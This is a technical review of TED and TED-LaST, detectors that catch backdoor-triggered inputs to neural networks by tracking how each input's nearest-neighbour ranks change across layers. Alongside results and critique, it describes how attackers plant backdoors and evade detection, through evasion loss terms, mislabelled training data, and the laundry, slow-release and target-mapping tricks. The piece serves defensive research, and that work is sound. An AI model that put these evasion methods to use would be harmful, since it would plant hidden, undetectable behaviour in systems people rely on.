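DAN makes layers comparable by standardising distances instead of using ranks. A rank depends only on the order of the reference photos, not on how far away they are. If every photo in the table above were ten times as far from the truck, the truck's rank would still be 3. A malicious activation can therefore be far from all clean photos and still have a rank of 1, which is a problem TED++ tries to fix.

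The rank also depends on a single neighbour. If the early layers represent one reference dog much as they would a truck, a triggered truck can get a low rank even when every other dog is far away. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that the nearest photo's rank may not be the best measure of closeness, and suggest that later work compare an input with the whole distribution of its predicted class.

### In what sense is this topology?

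Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a shape is in one piece or has a hole. It can describe closeness through neighbourhoods, without fixed units of distance, and Mo and colleagues start from this idea. They define the open ball around an activation v as B(v, r) = {v′ : d(v, v′) < r}, the set of all activations less than a distance r from v. Together, all such balls generate a topology on the space of activations.

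They then reason that a clean photo should have another photo of its class inside even a fairly small ball. The smallest useful radius is the distance to the nearest such photo. This radius isn't comparable from layer to layer, so they replace it with the rank Kᵢ. A ball that grows around the input's activation until it reaches the first reference photo of the predicted class will contain exactly Kᵢ − 1 other reference photos, all from other classes, if no two distances are equal.

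The rank is still not strictly a topological property, because it depends on how distance is measured. Suppose an input is at (0, 0), a reference dog at (3, 0) and a reference truck at (2, 2). The straight-line distance is 3 to the dog and about 2.8 to the truck, so the dog has rank 2. If distance is instead the sum of the horizontal and vertical steps, it is 3 to the dog and 4 to the truck, so the dog has rank 1. Both measures generate the same topology on the plane, but they give different ranks. TED computes a ranking of nearest neighbours, and "topological" describes the idea behind it more than the calculation.

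Other work on backdoors uses topology in the stricter sense. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used persistent homology, a method that tracks connected pieces and holes in data as the scale changes. Their data points were neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. They ran a set of inputs through the network, measured the correlation ρ between the activations of every two neurons, and used 1 − ρ as the distance between them. They then gradually raised a threshold and linked all pairs of neurons whose distance was below it. As more links appear, separate groups of neurons merge, and loops form and later fill in.

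The method records the pair of thresholds at which each group or loop appears and disappears. A plot of these pairs is called a persistence diagram. Zheng and colleagues found that backdoored networks had long-lasting loops that clean networks lacked. They interpreted these loops as shortcuts between neurons near the input and neurons near the output, through which a trigger can quickly change the prediction.

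That method evaluates a whole network, while TED scores one input at a time. The two are easy to confuse because their names are similar and because Mo and colleagues label a picture on TED's code page as a persistence diagram, which TED does not compute.

### Which layers TED reads

By default, TED reads every convolutional layer. These layers slide small filters across an image to pick out local patterns, and they make up most of a typical image classifier. The MNIST network has two. Mo and colleagues plot trajectories through 17 for PreAct-ResNet18, the network they used for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. TED can also read ReLU layers, which replace negative numbers with zero, and linear layers, which combine all their inputs at once and usually come near the end of the network.

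The choice of layers matters little in a deep network but a great deal in a shallow one. Mo and colleagues compared three sets of layers on CIFAR-10, using SSDT and the composite attack, a source-specific attack whose trigger is a piece cut from the photo itself. The table gives TED's AUROC.

| Attack | Network | Convolutional only | With ReLU | With ReLU and linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDT | PreAct-ResNet18 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
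| Composite | PreAct-ResNet18 | 0.949 | 0.977 | 0.985 |
| Composite | 4-layer network | 0.742 | 0.947 | 0.985 |

The TED paper attributes the low figure for the 4-layer network to its convolutional layers, which do not learn strong features in a network that shallow. It recommends reading every layer when a network has only a few. TED can also be used on a network without convolutional layers, and it reads both layers of one with just two linear layers.

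In deep networks, TED can often use fewer layers than it does by default, which saves computation. When Mo and colleagues ran it on a random selection of PreAct-ResNet18's convolutional layers, in some cases only a quarter of them, its accuracy against SSDT stayed mostly above 90% and its precision above 95%. This suggests that a malicious photo's unusual path shows up across many layers, so leaving some out does little harm.

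### What it costs to run

For each new photo, TED needs only the one pass through the network that the classifier already makes, while STRIP needs a separate prediction for every blend. TED's extra work is computing distances. With 17 layers, it computes 3,400 distances per new photo if there are 200 reference photos, and 17,000 if there are 1,000. It does not have to sort them, because the rank is one more than the number of reference photos that are closer to the new photo than the nearest one of the predicted class.

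Each distance takes longer to compute for a larger activation, so the computing time depends on which layers TED reads as well as how many. In the MNIST network, the first layer produces 82% of the activation values in the two convolutional layers. Storing both layers' activations for 200 reference photos takes about 4.5 million numbers, or 18 megabytes at four bytes each. Larger images and deeper networks need far more storage.

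Fitting the detector requires comparing every reference photo with every other one, so doubling the reference set roughly quadruples the work of fitting, which the defender does only once per network. It also doubles the work for each new photo. Mo and colleagues expect TED to be faster than Beatrix, SCAn and STRIP because its features are simple to extract, but they give no running times. Their choice of 20 reference photos per class is also the default in the version of TED that Le and colleagues wrote for their own experiments.

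## How well did TED do in its first tests?

Mo and colleagues tested TED on a language model and on five image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB, PubFig (celebrity faces), and 100 classes of ImageNet. The main test was against SSDT, the attack that the four earlier detectors had failed to catch or caught poorly.

### Results against SSDT

For each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Mo and colleagues trained a network with an SSDT backdoor. They tested TED on the same mixture of 4,000 images, half of them malicious, as the other detectors. The source class was the next one after the target class in the dataset's numbering. On MNIST, for example, a network with 7 as its target would classify an 8 with the trigger as a 7. With ten classes, about one training step in twelve trained the backdoor.

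According to the paper's appendix, TED's reference set had 20 images per class (200 in total) on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and 1,000 images on GTSRB, about 23 per class. But according to the main text, every detector had 1,000 clean images, so it is unclear whether TED used a fifth as much clean data as the other detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 or the same amount.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
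| Malicious images flagged (TPR) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean images flagged | 5.0% | 5.5% | 4.59% |
| Triggered but harmless images flagged | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy, as printed | 97.99% | 97.63% | 98.63% |
| Precision, as printed | 96.90% | 95.47% | 98.63% |

TED flagged about 5% of clean images, as expected from its threshold, and an even smaller share of the harmless images that contained a trigger. On GTSRB, it flagged 0.9% of these harmless images, while Beatrix flagged more than 60%. This is the best evidence that TED responds to a trigger's effect on the prediction rather than to the trigger itself.

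The printed precision for GTSRB is the same as the accuracy, probably because of a copying mistake. At the reported rates, TED would have flagged all 2,000 malicious images and about 55 harmless ones, for a precision of 2,000/2,055, or about 97.3%. The same calculation matches the printed precision exactly for CIFAR-10 and to within 0.1 percentage points for MNIST. The correction doesn't change TED's lead over the other detectors.

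Zero misses in 2,000 images suggests a true miss rate below about 0.15%, but only for that network. Another network with the same kind of backdoor might behave differently, and Mo and colleagues report one figure per dataset with no measure of spread. Such variation can be large. When Abad and colleagues repeated one attack ten times against a range of other defences, the attack's success rate varied widely for more than half of those defences.

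The MNIST result is also weak evidence for the idea of following an input's path through the network. TED used only two convolutional layers, so each image's trajectory had two ranks. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks are a better test because they gave 17 ranks per image.

### Attacks that other detectors were built to catch

Mo and colleagues then tried attacks that use only one of SSDT's two tricks, and compared TED with a detector designed for each. Nguyen and Tran's input-aware dynamic attack (2020) gives every photo its own trigger, but the backdoor works on photos from all classes. Beatrix was designed for this sort of attack.

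| Dataset | Detector | TPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TED | 91.6% | 99.34% | 95.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Beatrix | 99.0% | 95.40% | 97.20% |
| GTSRB | TED | 98.0% | 100% | 98.90% |
| GTSRB | Beatrix | 99.8% | 99.80% | 99.80% |

On CIFAR-10, TED missed 8.4% of malicious photos and Beatrix missed only 1%, although Mo and colleagues call the two detectors comparable. The thresholds may explain part of the gap. If half the test photos were malicious, as in the SSDT test, these precision figures imply that TED flagged about 0.6% of harmless photos and Beatrix about 4.8%. TED might have caught more malicious photos at Beatrix's false positive rate, but we can't tell how many more without an AUROC for this attack.

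Tang and colleagues built SCAn to detect the targeted contamination attack (TaCT), a source-specific attack with a static trigger. In their tests on TaCT, Mo and colleagues fixed the true positive rate and compared false positive rates.

| Dataset | TPR | FPR of TED | FPR of SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0.75% | 0.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 2.00% | 0.48% |
| GTSRB | 95% | 0% | 0.32% |
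| GTSRB | 99% | 0.90% | 1.10% |

SCAn was better on CIFAR-10, and TED was slightly better on GTSRB. These rates don't reflect TED's ability to catch the first malicious photo it receives, a practical advantage over SCAn, which needs to see dozens first. TED also caught 99.5% of TaCT's malicious images on an MNIST network with only two fully connected layers. It flagged no clean images and 2.5% of the triggered but harmless ones.

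The composite attack made a less effective backdoor, which worked on 84.25% of triggered photos. The network labelled only 85.62% of clean photos correctly. At an FPR of 5%, TED caught 94.73% of malicious photos and Beatrix caught 92.11%. TED's AUROC was 0.985, compared with 0.969 for Beatrix.

That lead depends on which layers TED reads. The 0.985 matches, to four decimal places, the result for the 4-layer network when TED reads every type of layer. With the default setting, TED scored only 0.742 on that network, far below Beatrix. A defender without malicious photos could not discover this by testing.

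Mo and colleagues published no results for the simplest backdoors, such as the white square that makes a network label any photo a dog, because existing detectors catch them. TED would probably catch them too, but Abad and colleagues warn against assuming that a defence handles easy attacks because it handles hard ones. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a defence called Incompatibility Clustering left a BadNets backdoor working on 93.8% of triggered photos.

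### Faces and ImageNet photos

PubFig has 83 classes of cropped faces, each 64 by 64 pixels. The ImageNet subset had 100 randomly chosen classes with 500 photos each. Mo and colleagues trained a deeper network, VGG16, on each dataset and planted an SSDT backdoor. The backdoor worked on 92.5% of triggered source-class photos in PubFig and 97.5% in ImageNet. TED used the convolutional, ReLU and linear layers, and its AUROC was 0.930 on PubFig and 0.997 on ImageNet.

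An AUROC of 0.930 means the clean face gets a more suspicious score than the malicious one in about 7% of random pairs. This is the lowest AUROC Mo and colleagues report for images on a deep network, and they do not explain it. One possible reason is that faces resemble one another in shape and texture, so a photo's neighbours in the early layers may indicate little about whose face it shows.

The tests on PubFig and the ImageNet subset used 200 reference photos per class, ten times as many as on CIFAR-10, for totals of 16,600 and 20,000 photos. Someone with that much clean, labelled data might consider training their own classifier instead of using one from an untrusted source.

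The networks also labelled over 99% of clean photos correctly, which is surprisingly high for ImageNet. The VGG-19 networks that Abad and colleagues trained without a backdoor reached about 68% on all 1,000 classes. TED's test used only 100 classes, which is easier, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the networks may have trained on some of the test photos. If they did, clean trajectories would look more consistent in the experiment than in real use.

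### Attacks designed to fool TED

An attacker who knows about TED wants malicious photos to have ordinary rank trajectories. The usual way to hide a backdoor from a known detector is to add a term to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that the network also learns to avoid detection. Training makes small changes to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Ranks provide no such direction, because most small changes leave the order of the neighbours the same, and the rank jumps when two neighbours swap places.

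Mo and colleagues therefore wrote three substitute terms that use distances, which do change smoothly.

- **Nearest neighbours:** the network incurs a penalty if a malicious image is closer to an image of another class than to any image of the target class.
- **The class centre:** training pulls malicious images towards the centre of the target class in the penultimate layer.
- **Early layers:** malicious images have to match clean images of the target class in the first few layers, in the hope that the later layers will then look normal too.

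They tested each attack on MNIST with ResNet-18, a deep network, and poisoned 2% of the training data. Accuracy and attack success rate both stayed above 99%. TED still caught every malicious image, with an AUROC of 0.99.

The attack that pulled images towards the class centre in the penultimate layer was unlikely to work, because an ordinary backdoor already brings malicious images close to the target class there, and TED detects differences in earlier layers. Matching the early layers was a better idea, but the images still had unusual ranks in the middle layers. Mo and colleagues gave each added term the same weight as the ordinary loss, and they report no tests with a heavier weight or with several terms together.

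They also tried changing the training labels. An attacker might label some clean photos of trucks "dog", for example. The network then learns to place some ordinary trucks among the dogs, so a triggered truck follows a path similar to theirs. In the MNIST version of this attack, TED caught every malicious image until the mislabelled share of the class passed 20%. At 50% it caught only half.

Mo and colleagues describe that last result as random guessing, which is too harsh if TED was still flagging about 5% of clean images. Flagging images at random at that rate would catch about 5% of the malicious ones, and TED caught 50%. The attack still defeats TED in the sense that a detector is of little use if it misses half of all malicious images.

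Mislabelling the training data also makes the network less accurate. With half of the class mislabelled, the network got only half of that class right. Mo and colleagues add that anybody checking the training data could easily find so many wrong labels. But TED's intended users may never see the training data, so they would have to notice the lost accuracy instead. They would need to check each class separately, because if one class in ten loses a fifth of its accuracy, the overall figure drops by only about two percentage points.

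### How much can MNIST show?

Mo and colleagues ran all of these adaptive tests on MNIST. They deserve some credit for running them, since only about 58% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered an adaptive attacker. But MNIST is a poor dataset for revealing differences between attacks. When Abad and colleagues tested other defences, the choice of trigger made little difference to the results on MNIST but was decisive on CIFAR-100.

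MNIST may also make TED in particular look better than it would on other images. Handwritten digits are fairly easy to tell apart by their raw pixels, so a network can start grouping them by class in its first layers. A triggered 8 that ends up among the 7s then has to leave a well-defined group, and that move is visible in its ranks. With trucks and dogs, the early layers carry less information about class, so a triggered image's ranks in those layers reveal less.

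In 2023 Mo and colleagues wrote that none of their attempts to break TED's main assumption had succeeded. A successful attack on MNIST would have exposed a real weakness in TED, but the failed attacks are much weaker evidence that TED can resist a determined attacker, because the reasons they failed may be specific to MNIST or to the three loss terms. By June 2025, Mo and colleagues acknowledged in *TED-LaST* that TED can be vulnerable to attacks that deliberately distort the features it uses.

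### The limits its authors admit

In their conference slides, Mo and colleagues list TED's need for clean data and access to the network's layers among its limitations. The paper adds a more basic limitation, which is that TED works only if malicious inputs follow a very different path from clean inputs of the target class. Nobody has proved that they must. Mo and colleagues concede that a future attack might succeed while keeping malicious activations close to clean ones of the target class throughout the network.

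Mo and colleagues also admit that TED raises false alarms on a network with no backdoor, at roughly the rate the defender chooses. They measured these false alarms and looked for ways to reduce them. Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed don't discuss what happens on a clean network.

One way is to reject a smaller share of the reference images. At every share tested from 1% to 5%, TED caught more than 92.5% of malicious images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The other is to use the four-standard-deviation rule, which had a TPR of 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and an FPR of 0.7% on a clean network.

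The rule assumes that clean scores follow a normal distribution, but the 0.7% false positive rate suggests that they do not. In a normal distribution, only about 0.003% of values are more than four standard deviations above the average, so TED flagged more than 200 times as many clean inputs as the assumption predicts. A defender who wants a particular false positive rate would do better to measure it on clean images than to rely on the formula.

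### How many alarms would be real?

In everyday use, malicious inputs would be much rarer than in these tests, and TED's precision would be lower. If p is the share of inputs that are malicious, the precision, or share of alarms that are real, is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 photos and one in every thousand is malicious, so 100 are malicious and 99,900 are harmless. The table first uses the 100% TPR from the SSDT tests with a 5% FPR, then the results of the four-standard-deviation rule.

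| Threshold | Malicious photos caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of clean photos rejected | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| Four standard deviations | about 92 | about 699 | 11.7% |

With the first threshold, TED catches every attack, but about 98% of its alarms are false. With the second, it misses about eight attacks but raises roughly 4,300 fewer false alarms.

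*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) described the same problem for computer networks. In its example, a small office's computers record 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both and has an FPR of 0.1% also raises about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. Based on studies of people who monitor power stations and factories, Axelsson expected most operators to stop trusting an alarm if even half of its warnings were false.

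For half of TED's alarms to be real in the example of 100,000 photos, its FPR would have to be about 0.1%, assuming it still caught every attack. A defender with only 200 reference images couldn't set a threshold for that rate by counting how many were rejected, because 0.1% of 200 is a fifth of an image. Measuring rates this low takes thousands of clean images, far more than the 20 per class that make TED attractive.

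Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, warn that a detector with a good TPR and FPR can still have low precision when attacks are rare. They found that a third of 30 papers from leading security conferences used performance measures that did not suit the application. Almost half evaluated their systems only in the laboratory, without discussing the practical limitations. The TED paper discusses false alarms but doesn't work out what they would mean when attacks are rare. All its tests used standard datasets and backdoors that the researchers had planted themselves.

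How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an input is flagged. At the 5% threshold, a person who checks every flagged photo would find one attack in about 51. A guard at a building with face recognition could probably handle that, since comparing a face with a name takes a few seconds. A car has to respond to a road sign at once, so there is no time for a person to check the alarm, and ignoring one genuine sign in twenty would itself be dangerous.

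Mo and colleagues also want TED to show whether a network has a backdoor at all, but the false alarms make this hard. TED flags about 5% of photos on a clean network and about 5.1% on a backdoored network that receives one malicious photo in a thousand. With a threshold based on 200 reference photos, chance alone can move the false positive rate by more than a percentage point, so the user would have to look at the flagged photos to tell whether the network has a backdoor.

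## How does TED-LaST deal with attacks designed to evade detection?

In 2023, Mo and colleagues tried several ways to break TED, all on handwritten digits. Their 2025 follow-up, TED-LaST, concerns attackers who change only the training data and its labels. "LaST" stands for laundry, slow release and target mapping, three tricks that these attackers use. Mo and colleagues found that combinations of these tricks could get many malicious photos past TED. TED-LaST computes the same ranks as TED but analyzes them differently.

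### How the three tricks blur a backdoor's traces

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, suggest two reasons why ordinary backdoors are easy to see inside a network. First, a white square has to outweigh everything else in a photo of a truck for the network to label it a dog, so the network learns an unusually strong signal for the square. Second, the network can fit the poisoned photos with a shortcut, "white square means dog", that has little to do with how it recognises real dogs. Malicious photos and clean photos of dogs then form separate clusters in the late layers.

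Laundry works against both. Because the laundry samples keep their correct labels, the network can't rely on the trigger alone, so the activations of a malicious photo reflect the rest of the photo as well as the trigger. This also makes the backdoor work less often.

Slow release recovers some of the loss. During training, the attacker uses only weakened or partial versions of the trigger, which vary from photo to photo. The attack itself uses the full trigger, which gives a stronger signal than any laundry sample did. The variation also keeps the poisoned photos from forming a compact cluster.

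With target mapping, one trigger leads to several target classes. For example, a truck with the trigger might be classified as a dog, while a ship with the same trigger is classified as a cat. In a more complex version, the target class also depends on a property of the trigger, such as its intensity. This spreads the malicious photos across several classes, and the network has to combine the trigger with other features to pick the class.

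Qi and colleagues combined laundry and slow release in two attacks. Adap-Blend uses a faint pattern spread over the whole photo, and Adap-Patch uses several small patches. They tested both on CIFAR-10 against four defences that search the training data for separate clusters. The strongest, SPECTRE, removed at least 96% of the poisoned photos in each of six ordinary attacks, but only 6.9% in Adap-Blend and none in Adap-Patch.

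Adap-Blend needs both laundry and weakened, varied triggers. SPECTRE detected 67% of its poisoned photos when laundry was removed, and 28% when the triggers were neither weakened nor varied. In the second case, the backdoor also worked on only about half of the triggered photos.

The attacks left a difference between poisoned and clean photos, though a much smaller one than ordinary attacks leave. Qi and colleagues found it by using their knowledge of which photos were poisoned to find the best boundary between the two groups. A detector could still succeed if it found the difference without that knowledge.

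Mo and colleagues added target mapping to these two tricks and named the results Enhanced Adaptive Attacks.

### Why TED misses some of these photos

TED fits one outlier detector to the clean trajectories of all classes. In the TED-LaST paper, Mo and colleagues argue that this detector accepts too wide a range of trajectories as normal. A backdoored truck image that the network classifies as a dog can evade detection if its trajectory would be normal for a clean image of any class, even if it doesn't resemble a dog's.

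Suppose that clean photos of all classes have an average rank of 3 at some layer, with a standard deviation of 2. A rank of 5 is then one standard deviation above the overall average, which is not unusual. But if the dog photos among them have an average rank of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4, a rank of 5 is 9.5 standard deviations above the average for dogs.

Mo and colleagues argue that TED can also miss malicious photos that stay close to the target class at nearly every layer. Such a photo may be slightly too far from the reference dogs throughout the network but never far enough to stand out. They blame TED for treating all layers equally, even though clean photos follow a regular pattern at some layers and a noisy one at others. This criticism is only partly fair, because TED standardises the ranks, which already gives less weight to the noisy layers.

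Le and colleagues also list both of Qi's attacks among those that TED handles badly, though they attribute this to TED's ranks rather than to the detector fitted to them.

### How far a trajectory travels

To support the first diagnosis, Mo and colleagues measured how much each photo's rank changes on its way through the network. They call this the cumulative topological distance (CTD):

CTD = Σᵢ |Kᵢ₊₁ − Kᵢ|,

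where Kᵢ is the rank at layer i and the sum runs over every pair of neighbouring layers. In the earlier four-layer example, the triggered truck had the trajectory (5, 5, 3, 1), so its CTD is 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. The clean dog had (2, 1, 1, 1), which gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.

If a photo's ranks never rise, the CTD is the first rank minus the last. Each rise adds to the CTD, and so does the fall that follows. A high CTD means that the photo started far from its predicted class, moved away from it in later layers, or both.

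On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues found that malicious photos tended to have higher CTDs than clean photos with the same predicted class. This held for Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch, and both target classes of two Enhanced Adaptive Attacks. The gap within a single class suggests that a detector fitted to that class alone could pick up a difference that a shared detector misses.

The CTD helps motivate the design of TED-LaST, but TED-LaST does not use it to score inputs. Such a score would lose useful information. For example, the trajectories (5, 5, 3, 1) and (5, 3, 1, 1) both have a CTD of 4, although the second approaches its class a layer earlier.

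### One detector for each class

TED-LaST prepares for a network as follows.

1. Compute the rank trajectory of every clean photo, as in TED.
2. For each class, calculate a weight for every layer.
3. Multiply each photo's ranks by the weights for its predicted class.
4. For each class, fit a separate PCA detector to the weighted trajectories of the photos that the network assigns to it, and set a separate threshold.

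TED-LaST checks each new photo with the detector for its predicted class. If the network classifies a photo as a dog, TED-LaST multiplies the photo's ranks by the dog weights, scores the result with the dog detector and compares the score with the dog threshold. This adds very little work to what TED does for each photo, since the weights and detectors are prepared in advance.

The formula for the threshold contains a slip. Mo and colleagues set the threshold at the "α-quantile" of the clean scores, with α = 0.05, and flag anything above it. Taken literally, this would flag 95% of clean photos. They want a false positive rate of 5%, so the threshold must be the 95th percentile of the clean scores.

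Mo and colleagues call the approach "label-supervised" and assume the defender has clean photos with correct labels, but the algorithm groups the photos by the class that the network predicts. In their CIFAR-10 networks with combined attacks, the network labelled between 78% and 86% of clean photos correctly, so perhaps a fifth of the photos used to fit the dog detector show something other than a dog. Those photos probably have unusual trajectories for a dog, which would again widen the range of trajectories that the detector treats as normal. A defender with correct labels could leave them out, but clean photos that the network misclassifies would then be more likely to cause false alarms.

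### Weighting the layers

The weights are meant to emphasise layers where a class is well separated from the others. To find these layers, TED-LaST builds a graph at every layer. Each clean photo is a point linked to its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is the square root of the number of photos, or about 45 for 2,000 photos. If dog photos link mostly to other dog photos, the layer separates dogs well.

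TED-LaST measures this with modularity, a standard quantity from the study of networks. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if links were placed at random while every point kept its number of links. Here the two groups are the photos that the neural network classifies as dogs and all the other photos.

The documentation for NetworkX's *modularity*, a function in a widely used Python library, gives the formula as

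Q = Σ (L/m − γ(k/2m)²),

where the sum runs over the groups, m is the number of links in the whole graph, L is the number inside the group, and k is the number of link ends attached to the group's points. The resolution parameter γ is normally 1.

Suppose three dogs all link to one another, three trucks do the same, and one more link joins a dog to a truck. The graph has seven links. Each group contains three of those links and seven of the 14 link ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36.

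In the TED-LaST paper, the first term multiplies the number of links inside the group by m instead of dividing it by m. In the same example, that would give 2 × (7 × 3 − 0.25) = 41.5, but modularity cannot exceed 1, so this is almost certainly a misprint. Copying it into code might not do much harm, because the next step rescales the values. Both versions would give identical weights if every layer's graph had the same number of links and each group had the same share of link ends.

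For layer i and a given class, the weight is

λᵢ = (Qᵢ − Qmin) / (Qmax − Qmin),

where Qmin and Qmax are the lowest and highest modularity of that class at any layer. The layer that separates the class best gets a weight of 1. The one that separates it worst gets 0, so TED-LaST ignores it completely.

Some rescaling is necessary because the maximum modularity depends on the number of classes. With ten equally large classes whose photos have equal numbers of links, a perfectly separated class has a modularity of only 1 − (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.18. With 43 such classes, the maximum is about 0.05. But rescaling can exaggerate trivial differences. If a class had modularities of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17 across three layers, the layers' weights would be 0, 0.5 and 1.

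### Do the weights favour the right layers?

In the four-layer example, suppose the dog class's modularity rises from layer to layer, giving weights of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Clean dog, ranks | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean dog, weighted | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Triggered truck, ranks | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Triggered truck, weighted | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

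After weighting, the dog and the truck differ most at layer 3 instead of layer 2. They don't differ at the layer with the highest weight.

The example is invented, but weights that rise with depth are realistic. According to *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity* (2021), modularity tends to increase with depth, although it falls or levels off at particular layers. TED-LaST therefore probably gives the most weight to late layers, where the classes are most clearly separated but a malicious photo may already have reached the target class. Modularity measures how well a layer separates clean classes from one another, not how well it separates malicious photos from clean ones. Chen and colleagues' work on DAN had already shown that the last layers aren't always the best place to detect a backdoor.

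Mo and colleagues plot the ranks before and after weighting and describe the weighted ranks as better separated. However, the weights multiply the clean and malicious ranks at a given layer by the same number, so they can change how much that layer contributes to the final score but can't improve the separation within it.

Even that effect may be mostly lost. If the PCA detector standardises its inputs, as PyOD's does by default, it divides each layer's ranks by their standard deviation. Multiplying the ranks by 0.2 also multiplies their standard deviation by 0.2, so the division cancels the weight exactly. Only a weight of zero would still have an effect. Mo and colleagues use PyOD, so their nonzero weights can work as intended only if they turned standardisation off.

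In either case, implementers should remove the layer with zero weight before fitting the detector. PyOD's score divides by each direction's share of the clean variation, and that share is zero for a layer whose values are all zero.

### Results against the combined attacks

Mo and colleagues used 200 clean photos per class, or 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 8,600 for GTSRB. They read the outputs of the convolutional and linear layers of ResNet-20, a network with about 20 layers. For Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, they tested each detector on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 clean photos.

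The table gives the F1 scores as percentages. The share of malicious photos caught is a calculation from the published precision and F1.

| Dataset | Attack | F1, TED | F1, TED-LaST | Caught by TED | Caught by TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 69.4 | 93.7 | 57% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 79.3 | 92.9 | 70% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | All three tricks | 76.4 | 87.9 | 67% | 85% |
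| GTSRB | Adap-Blend | 95.4 | 96.7 | 96% | 97% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Patch | 60.1 | 98.0 | 45% | about 100% |
| GTSRB | All three tricks | 95.6 | 97.7 | 96% | about 100% |

TED missed 43% of the malicious photos in the Adap-Blend attack on CIFAR-10, and more than half in the Adap-Patch attack on GTSRB. The attackers had no control over the training process and could not have known about TED, because Qi's attacks are older. TED-LaST caught most of the photos that TED missed.

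TED detected most of the attacks well on GTSRB, a dataset of road signs. Its F1 score was never below 95.1 in the twelve settings that Mo and colleagues built from different combinations of tricks. TED-LaST scored the same in three of these settings and slightly higher in the rest. Some of the gains are as small as 0.1 points, which is not meaningful in a single test of this size. It is unclear why Adap-Patch alone causes such a collapse on GTSRB.

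More tricks did not always make an attack harder to detect. Against an attack that combined slow release with the more complex kind of target mapping, TED's F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 58.7 and TED-LaST's was 85.6, their lowest in these tests. Adding laundry to that attack raised the scores to 76.4 and 87.9. The details of an attack also matter. Mo and colleagues built their own attack from laundry and slow release, the same two tricks as in Adap-Blend, and TED's F1 score against it was 92.2.

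The tests also cover the simplest backdoors, for which the original paper had no results. Against a plain square trigger that works on every class, TED's F1 score was 93.1 on CIFAR-10 and 97.0 on GTSRB, while TED-LaST's was 98.0 and 97.0.

### What the higher F1 scores cost

In four settings on CIFAR-10, TED-LaST had lower precision than TED, but its F1 score was higher because it caught more malicious photos. With slow release and source-specific target mapping, for example, precision fell from 94.7% to 92.9% while F1 rose from 75.3 to 88.0.

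If half the test photos were malicious, as in the tests of Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, these figures imply that TED caught about 62% of malicious photos in that setting and flagged 3.5% of clean ones, while TED-LaST caught 84% and flagged 6.4%. Across the four settings, the implied false positive rates were about 3% to 5% for TED and about 6% to 7% for TED-LaST. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stricter threshold, which TED's users could also have chosen.

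Against Adap-Blend, the AUROC rose from 0.869 to 0.981, so a stricter threshold does not explain the gain. Mo and colleagues give no AUROC for the four settings where precision fell.

Like TED, TED-LaST is tuned to flag 5% of clean photos, so when attacks are rare, nearly all of its alarms will be false.

The networks were not very accurate, scoring between 77.9% and 86.4% on clean CIFAR-10 photos in the twelve settings. Qi and colleagues used the same kind of network and reached 91.5% with an ordinary patch backdoor. The tricks can't be the only cause of the lower accuracy, because it was just 86.4% even with the plain square. An attacker would want to distribute a more accurate network, and it is hard to predict whether TED-LaST would do better or worse on one.

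### Larger photos

Mo and colleagues also tested TED-LaST on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, using photos of 224 by 224 pixels and a much deeper network, ResNet-101. They expected this to be harder because clean photos also move farther through the ranks when there are more classes. The F1 scores ranged from 87.1, for laundry and slow release without target mapping, to 98.1. With all three tricks together, the score was 97.2.

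These results show that TED-LaST works well on photos of a realistic size. The networks labelled between 78.5% and 84.2% of clean photos correctly, which is more believable than the 99% in the original TED paper's ImageNet test. But Mo and colleagues did not run TED on the same networks, so we can't tell from these tests whether TED-LaST works better than TED.

### Which of the two changes helps?

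Mo and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10. To test the class-specific detectors, they started with a detector fitted only to clean photos of the predicted class, then added photos from other randomly chosen classes, one class at a time. The AUROC fell with every addition, and it fell most with the first. Overall, it dropped from roughly 0.94 to 0.82 for Adap-Blend and from about 0.96 to 0.90 for Adap-Patch. This is good evidence for the first diagnosis, since only the clean photos used to define normal behaviour changed.

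However, the starting value for Adap-Blend is lower than the 0.981 that Mo and colleagues report for the full method against the same attack, and the layer weights are too weak to explain the difference.

They tested those weights on malicious photos with different CTDs, because they reasoned that photos with lower CTDs are harder to detect. Weighting always improved detection, and it helped more with harder photos. But AUROC rose by only about 0.001 to 0.0025 for Adap-Blend and 0.002 to 0.005 for Adap-Patch. A gain of 0.005 means that the detector correctly ranks one more out of every 200 random pairs of a malicious and a clean photo.

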